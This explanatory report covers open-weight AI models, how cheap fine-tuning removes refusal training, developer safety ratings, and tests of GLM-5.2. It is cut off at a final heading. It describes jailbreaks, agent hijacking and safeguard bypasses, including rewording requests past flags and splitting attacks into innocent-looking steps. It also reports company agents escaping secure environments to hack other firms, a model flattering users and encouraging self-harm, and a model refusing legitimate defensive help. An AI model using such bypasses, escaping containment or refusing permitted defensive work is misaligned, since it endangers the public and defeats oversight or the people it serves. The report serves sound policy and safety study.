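# Uneven safety practices among AI developers, and how fine-tuning open-weight models removes their safeguards

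## What is an open-weight model, and which safeguards does release remove?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through an app or programming interface that the developer controls. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to decline requests for things like malicious software or weapon designs, though some take far more care over this than others. Once a model's weights are public, a short course of further training can remove most of its refusals, even if the developer trained it carefully. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models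 by only four to seven months in cyber skills.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model computes which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, given the text so far. The weights are the numbers in that computation, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as adjusting how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, stored in a file of about 350 gigabytes. The program that runs them is fairly generic, so anyone who has the file effectively has the model.

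Training sets the weights. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer starts from random values, shows the model some text, adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next word more probable, and repeats this over trillions of word fragments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

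A model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. The developer therefore trains it further on a smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should answer. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and training on them is called refusal training. It adjusts the same weights that pretraining set rather than adding a separate mechanism, and the model retains most of what it learned about subjects such as chemistry and computer security.

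Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A law firm can fine-tune a model to draft contracts, and someone else can use the same procedure with different examples to make that model stop refusing requests.

Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a low-rank method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original alone. A model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. Take one such matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. The method freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ (with $d$ rows and $r$ columns) and $A$ (with $r$ rows and $k$ columns), where $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The model then computes with

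$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. A GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds about 151 million numbers, while with $r = 4$ the two thin matrices together hold about 98,000. Hu and colleagues attached add-ons to only some of the matrices, and the add-on for the whole of GPT-3 came to 35 megabytes. Memory needs during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and on their tests the results matched or beat those of full fine-tuning. After training, one can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the altered model runs as fast as the original. Changing a model therefore takes a tiny fraction of the resources needed to make one, and people can share the change as a small file.

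People often call downloadable models "open source", but this is usually wrong because developers seldom publish the training data and code with the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access, from models no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to full release of weights, data and code. The scale also includes closed models that customers can fine-tune on the developer's servers. Researchers have broken safeguards through such services too, but the developer can still inspect the customer's training data, test the resulting model and cut off the customer's access.

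### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

A safeguard survives release only if it is built into the model's weights. Refusal training changes the weights, so the download includes its effects. It also includes the gaps in knowledge that a developer creates by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's computers, so the download does not include them.

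A large closed service now has many of these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the company released Astra, a model with very strong hacking abilities, describes trained refusals as one layer, with classifiers, later analysis of usage and disruption of malicious users on top. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Trained refusals alone would not have been enough. In OpenAI's tests with adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, so about one in twelve still got past that layer.

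### One request, followed twice

Suppose someone asks a closed model for a working attack on the software that runs a hospital's network. Each step that follows is a practice that Anthropic or OpenAI has described, though no single company necessarily does them all.

To use a model hosted by its developer, a person needs an account. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list identity verification and a separate verification programme for cyber work, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk. A classifier then checks the request. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a request that triggers the cyber classifier goes to a less capable model, with a notice to the user, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same rerouting for dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company can also steer the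 answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text a model reads before the user's words. If the request passes these safeguards, the model may still refuse it. If the model answers, a classifier can still catch the output. If the answer reaches the user, staff looking for patterns of misuse may later find it and ban the account.

The developer of a hosted model can also patch the service or switch it off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass may not have been very useful, since weaker models found the same software flaws in Anthropic's tests. But three days after the model's launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.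 It then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored the service on July 1.

Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and types the same request into a program on a private machine. There is no account to verify or ban, no classifier unless the person installs one, and the person writes the system prompt. Of those protections, only the trained refusal remains. It may fail even in an unaltered copy. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. If a model refuses more firmly, the person can fine-tune it or find a stripped model, a copy from which somebody else has already removed most of the refusals. Nobody reviews the output afterwards, and if the developer hears of the problem and publishes a safer version,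 the person can keep using the old one.

Many people instead use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and that company can put filters and account checks back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, says businesses may need to do this to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. Release therefore makes system-level safeguards optional, and the people they are meant to stop are the most likely to run a model without them.

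### Why the risk is hard to manage afterwards

Casper and colleagues, a group that includes staff of AISI and of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, write that filters that run outside the model are worth releasing with its weights, but that anyone running the model can trivially disable them. Users can also change the weights themselves. They claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at most make that fine-tuning burdensome.

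The developer also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual misusers but not for a motivated person, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

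A developer also cannot monitor copies on other people's machines, so it cannot enforce its usage policies. Without monitoring, it is hard for researchers to learn how widely a model has spread or what people do with it, so estimates of harm could be too high or too low.

The long supply chain is another problem. One team releases a model, another fine-tunes it, a third shrinks it to run on cheaper hardware and a fourth builds an app on the result, perhaps in four countries. Any of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, by accident or as a deliberate backdoor, making it hard to tell who should answer for the damage. Later versions inherit flaws in the original model, but fixes reach only the people who choose to install them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They accept that safety training is the only mitigation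 that still works after release. Their framework is useful evidence because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

Most of this follows from what it means to download a model, so no experiment could overturn it. The exception is the claim about changing weights, which depends on how much effort tampering takes, and that could change as defences improve. If refusals in the weights were hard to remove, losing the filters would matter much less. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models already takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits who can do it. But they also note that one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

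### What openness is good for

Despite these losses, open release has benefits that a closed service has trouble matching. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and the provider cannot alter or withdraw that copy. Running one can be very cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got further. Users can adapt a model to a minority language or a specialised job that its developer would not work on. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims more thoroughly when they have them. Open release also spreads the ability to build and study AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that these benefits may outweigh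 the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, so the dispute is mainly about more capable models.

### Deliberate tampering and accidental loss

Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards, even unintentionally. Somebody who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples is trying to remove its refusals. A clinic that fine-tunes the same model to write better medical notes may also remove some of them by accident.

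Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing such damage, reviews earlier experiments in which training on a standard set of instructions made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers saw the same effect in several families of open-weight models and with low-rank fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic content does little to prevent this kind of damage.

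Accidental and deliberate removal of safeguards call for different remedies. The clinic has good reason to test its model after fine-tuning and restore the refusals if they have weakened, but somebody there has to know to check. Someone who removes the refusals on purpose will skip the test and discard any repair tool. A safeguard that survives careless customisation is worth having for the clinic, but it could still fail quickly against someone trying to break it.

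## How much do AI developers' safety practices differ?

AI developers differ widely in what they publish about safety and in how readily their models help with dangerous tasks, even before anyone tampers with the models. Companies that publish more detailed safety documents often have better-protected models, but the correlation is weak, so the documents and the models' safeguards need to be assessed separately.

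### What companies publish

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until June 3, mostly from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, which cover 37 indicators. The domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a document in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

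The overall score is the average of the six domain grades, on a scale where F is 0, C is 2 and A+ is 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Governance | Published framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes | Yes |
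| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No | No |

The three failing companies are xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, so weak practice occurs across countries and legal systems. But the top four companies are all American or American-owned, and all three Chinese companies are in the bottom five. Of the eight companies that the institute also graded in December 2025, four have since received lower grades and only Meta has received a higher one. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military work, may account for some of these changes.

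Half of the overall score comes from frameworks, governance and information sharing, where the evidence is mostly what a company has written, signed or disclosed, so a company that does careful work but says nothing about it will score badly. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

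Mistral objected on different grounds, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the method penalises open models, whose business users can build in the safety controls they need. This is partly fair, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, and a company that publishes its weights cannot promise that. But a company can publish both model weights and a safety framework, as OpenAI has.

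Axios also notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several graders share its concerns. This probably matters most for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. But averaging the grades in the other five domains puts the companies in almost the same order, so pessimism about existential risk would not explain the ranking.

The index includes some evidence about how models behave. Four of the nine indicators under current harms are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored higher than Meta in this domain, although Meta is well ahead of them on frameworks. But the grade for this domain also reflects privacy, watermarking, military contracts and past incidents, and the graders marked Meta down partly for its record on children's safety. Readers can't tell from a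 C- whether a particular model would help write a working cyberattack, because finding that out requires testing the model itself.

### What happened when testers asked

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as a private user might. It tested American models through their developers' services, with the usual system-level safeguards switched on.

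The first test used 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading a network's defences. CAISI then repeated the requests with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. For each model, it chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

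The second test had GLM-5.2 work as an agent, able to use software tools over many steps. In each of ten tasks, it received a vulnerable version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It had up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it could, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It never refused. The tasks were not obviously malicious, since security professionals write exploits for legitimate reasons. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive hacking when the request is not overtly malicious.

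CAISI tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. The graders measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the results don't show whether the answers would help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent will read. None of 31 public attacks worked against it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Z.ai had evidently given some attention to security, and this kind of protection benefits its own users.

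CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only prompting. It did not test a version with the refusal training removed. Someone with the weights can remove that training, and the model would then refuse far fewer of the 30 malicious requests, most of which it declined in CAISI's test. Misuse is therefore probably easier than CAISI's results show. Outsiders can normally only prompt a closed model.

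The comparison is also between Z.ai's bare model and the American developers' complete services. Classifiers around the American models may have produced some of their refusals, so the results do not prove that Z.ai took less care than Anthropic or OpenAI in training its model to refuse. They do show what a person would encounter in practice with each, which matters more for misuse.

GLM-5.2 was also worse at hacking than the American models. On the full set of 41 exploit tasks, it reached 21% of the possible milestones, against 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards on those three models to measure what they could do. An attacker using GLM-5.2 would therefore have a less capable model, but one that did not refuse the tasks.

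SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, also tested GLM-5.2 and got a starker result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

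This looks inconsistent with CAISI's first test, in which GLM-5.2 refused most requests. The most likely explanation is the wording. CAISI wrote those 30 requests to sound malicious, while SaferAI's tasks may have resembled the exploit work that GLM-5.2 also accepted from CAISI. If so, both evaluations suggest that the model recognised bad intentions when they were stated, but seldom refused dangerous work when they were not.

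GLM-5.2 does not seem to be unusual. The British institute AISI describes its evaluations of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

### How developers release their strongest models

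Developers also disagree about who should get a model with dangerous abilities. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In June 2026 the company split its next release in two. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, which had strong cyber safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for approved organisations.

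The US government soon helped decide who was on that list. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June also covered Mythos 5, but the Commerce Department let the restricted model return first, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. On June 26 the department cleared about 100 vetted American organisations to use it, including infrastructure operators, federal agencies and security firms.

OpenAI also varies access by user. It offers a separate model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more capable and more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes registration as a lasting requirement at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies can therefore allow a known security team to do things they would refuse a stranger. This helps with dual-use work, where the request alone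 often does not show whether the person is defending or attacking a system.

A developer that publishes weights gives up this option. Z.ai also told the public little about the risks of GLM-5.2. CAISI notes that the company released no results for cyber abilities, agent security or safeguards, although it published coding scores. The Next Web reports that it published no safety framework for the model either.

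Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, and held back the weights for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen write that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to a downloaded copy.

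Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so these figures deserve some caution, but they fit what CAISI and SaferAI found with Z.ai's previous model.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai justified releasing such models by arguing that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Anthropic's approach does favour organisations that are large or well connected enough to get approval. Comparing safeguards cannot show whether open release helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

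### Chinese frameworks and commitments

Chinese developers do some safety work of their own. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested models for cyber offence, manipulation, deception and other risks under a framework that the laboratory helped to develop. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models with routine monitoring. They must add stronger protections to yellow models and control their release, and they must suspend development or deployment of red models until they have reduced the risk. As written, the framework is close to what American companies promise.

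However, a research laboratory's framework does not bind the companies that release the best-known Chinese models. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It gave some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one grader dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai helped produce the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, but this does not commit it to following the framework for a particular model.

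Chinese companies must also follow binding national rules. The index's staff gave the graders a summary of these rules so that they would not judge every company by American habits of voluntary disclosure. According to the Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A Chinese company can therefore work hard to comply without doing much about the misuse that CAISI tested.

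### Are practices converging?

AI developers increasingly agree on which dangers to look for and what a protected service should include. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that nearly all published safety frameworks now set thresholds for offensive cyber abilities and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Five of the nine companies in the index have such a framework. Z.ai describes protecting GLM-5.3 with screening, monitoring and refusal training, much as OpenAI and Anthropic describe protecting their own services.

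Companies agree much less on what to do once they find a danger, so having a framework guarantees less than the table might suggest. The Future of Life Institute notes that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers. xAI's framework names no one with the authority to decide, so the graders considered its thresholds effectively non-binding.

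Safety practices have also converged partly because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. These changes make the leaders' commitments more like those of companies that never made such a pledge, without making anyone safer.

Developers are therefore fairly described as fragmented in their release decisions and in how their models respond to dangerous work, but less so in the risks they say they worry about. Practice varies even among developers that publish weights. OpenAI released a detailed report with its gpt-oss models, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with no results on safeguards.

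### Do the leaders' safeguards work?

Safeguards make misuse harder but do not reliably prevent it. The security company Gray Swan tests how well 54 models resist jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave a single attempt against Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of success for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%.

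These rates are low for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 69% of the time. At 1.4%, the figure would be about 25%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that notices the first few can ban the account. Monitoring is therefore very important for a closed model, and the same success rate would be more worrying for an open-weight one.

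Other testers have found more serious weaknesses. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Real attackers have also got past safeguards. Anthropic has described a hacking campaign whose operators got Claude's help by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2, but Anthropic could investigate the campaign because it ran the service. Anthropic now invites security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a public programme, and it can fix the service when they do.

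The leaders have also failed to contain their own models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Safeguards against malicious customers do not address this problem. The Future of Life Institute had already identified a related gap at OpenAI, which disclosed that outside testing was completed only after a period of broad internal use. The institute also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, so much of the evidence that the leaders' safeguards work still comes from the leaders themselves.

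Strict safeguards can also block people who are defending against an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, among other companies. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), a commercial frontier model refused to help Hugging Face's staff fight off the intrusion, so they turned to GLM-5.2. CAISI and SaferAI had counted it against GLM-5.2 that it complies with requests for exploit work, but this was useful to the victim of an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot change its defences that fast.

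## Why can one less careful developer weaken everyone's safeguards?

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that is capable enough and won't refuse the request. They can try several and use whichever is easiest to get help from, so strict safeguards at one company mainly stop people who have no easier alternative. If the easiest model has open weights, the attacker can download a copy and keep using it, whatever its developer or anyone else does later.

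A formula makes the argument more precise. Let $a_i$ be how able model $i$ is at some kind of harmful task, and $b_i$ the effort it takes to get past its safeguards. For a task that requires ability $k$, the protection everyone ends up with is

$$P(k) = \min_{i\,:\,a_i \ge k} b_i,$$

the lowest barrier among the models good enough for the task. A company that strengthens its own safeguards raises $P(k)$ only if its model was the easiest one to misuse. A new model with weak safeguards can lower $P(k)$ for every task it can do, but it has no effect on tasks beyond its ability. An open-weight model also stays in the comparison for good, whereas a closed one drops out when its developer switches it off.

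### Weakest-link public goods

Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good. A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, such as flood protection. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least careful citizen determines how safe the island is. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

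Hirshleifer's conclusion was fairly optimistic. People usually spend too little on public goods because each hopes to benefit from what the others pay for. But on the island, anyone who skimps lowers the protection for everyone, themselves included. If the islanders are much alike, they have good reason to match one another's dikes, and voluntary effort comes closer to the ideal than it would for an ordinary public good.

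AI developers have much less of this incentive. The islander with the low dike gets flooded too, but a company that publishes a poorly protected model gains users and publicity. Most of the damage from misuse falls on people elsewhere. Developers also disagree about how likely the damage is, and the least worried one sets the level of protection for everyone. The others may decide that spending more on their own safeguards achieves little.

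Attackers don't always seek out the least protected model, though. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes an investigation by OALABS Research into a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. He claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

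The attacker didn't need a less protected model, so open-weight release is not to blame for these break-ins. Uren attributes them to the dual-use nature of hacking requests, which is a problem for every developer. But closed models have since become stricter about cyber work, which gives attackers like him more reason to switch to open-weight models. Uren thinks the attacker could now get the same automation by running Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer.

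### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning developer can make a dangerous release. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take some step alone and everyone wants what is best for all. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it, even if nearly everyone else correctly thinks it harmful. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. The work is published if just one of them believes that publication would help people build defences.

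Publishing weights has the same structure. Suppose $n$ developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each independently releases it with probability $p$. The chance that all of them hold back is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one release is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$, the probability of at least one release is 40% for 10 developers and 64% for 20, even though each developer is 95% likely to hold back.

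Nobody has a good estimate of $p$, and the independence assumption matters a lot. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often reach the same decision. If they always did, the chance of at least one release would be 5%, however many developers there were. If they decided together half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 23% for 10 developers. The expected number of releases for 10 developers is 0.5 in every case, but correlation makes it less likely that any release happens and more likely that several happen together. For misuse this is mostly an improvement, because an attacker needs only one model and further releases add little.

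Restraint by some developers can also make release more attractive to others. When most withhold their weights, one that publishes has the open-weight market to itself. If 10 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing, this effect raises the chance of at least one release above the 40% expected if they decided independently. It could reach 50% if no two ever released together.

The developers probably don't share one value of $p$ either. Suppose nine have a 1% chance of releasing and the tenth has a 50% chance. The chance of at least one release is then 54%. If the nine careful developers cut their own chances to zero, the overall chance falls only to 50%, but persuading the tenth to be as careful as the rest would cut it to about 10%. This is a strong reason to focus on the least careful developer before asking more of the most careful ones.

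Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of such a group be less willing to act alone than their own estimates suggest. They might defer to a majority, or consider what it implies if no one else is in favour. A developer about to publish weights could ask why others with similar models have not. But this advice is for people who care about the common good and may have misjudged it, so it gives a company that releases weights for commercial reasons no motive to stop. The opposite problem arises if any member can veto a step, because the most pessimistic member will block some steps that are worth taking.

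### Racing and the pressure on standards

Competition can change how cautious each developer is, which this section has so far treated as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Team $i$ has capability $c_i$ and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c_i - s_i$ wins. The winner's system is safe with probability $s_i$, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

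Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by going below $s - \Delta$. It would rather do that than lose if $s - \Delta > (1-e)s$, which simplifies to $s > \Delta/e$. The leader can therefore be no more careful than

$$s = \min(1, \Delta/e)$$

without giving the runner-up a reason to cut corners and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and $e = 1$, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If $e$ is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. A leader can afford to be completely safe only when its lead is at least as large as $e$.

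Armstrong and colleagues found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing how the teams compare can also raise it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win. Their model of the race fits misuse imperfectly because only the winner's system can cause harm, whereas in practice a company in fifth place can publish the model that attackers use. But their results suggest that as open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones, the leaders will find it harder to be careful.

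### What the frameworks say about rivals

Some companies have written this pressure into their safety frameworks. When OpenAI announced the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

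Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The conditions are sensible, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once attackers can use a rival's unprotected model, a developer that relaxes its own safeguards adds little to the overall risk, so the condition would be easiest to meet in the situation the clause was written for. The developer also promises to remain more protective than the rival, but the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the less this promise requires.

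According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may change. When OpenAI classified Astra on September 1, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from stronger recommendations for the whole industry, about which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

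In an appendix, Anthropic makes some commitments that depend on what its rivals do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind. For other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

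However, Anthropic has not given itself permission to drop its current safeguards, and it still plans to maintain or improve its filters against chemical and biological weapons whatever other developers do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite that introduced this structure, found that the company had dropped its pledge to pause but had not lowered any existing protections. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

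Other companies have used similar reasoning. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind called the safety of frontier AI a global public good and said that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did. Meta based the thresholds in its first framework, from the same month, on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. By that standard, each release of a dangerous model makes the next comparable release easier to justify, because the next model would no longer be unique.

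These clauses show what the companies have reserved the right to do, not what they have done. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra even though capable open-weight models were already available. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and described the pause as commercially costly. The company now wants shared limits for all developers, because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

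### The June 2026 export directive

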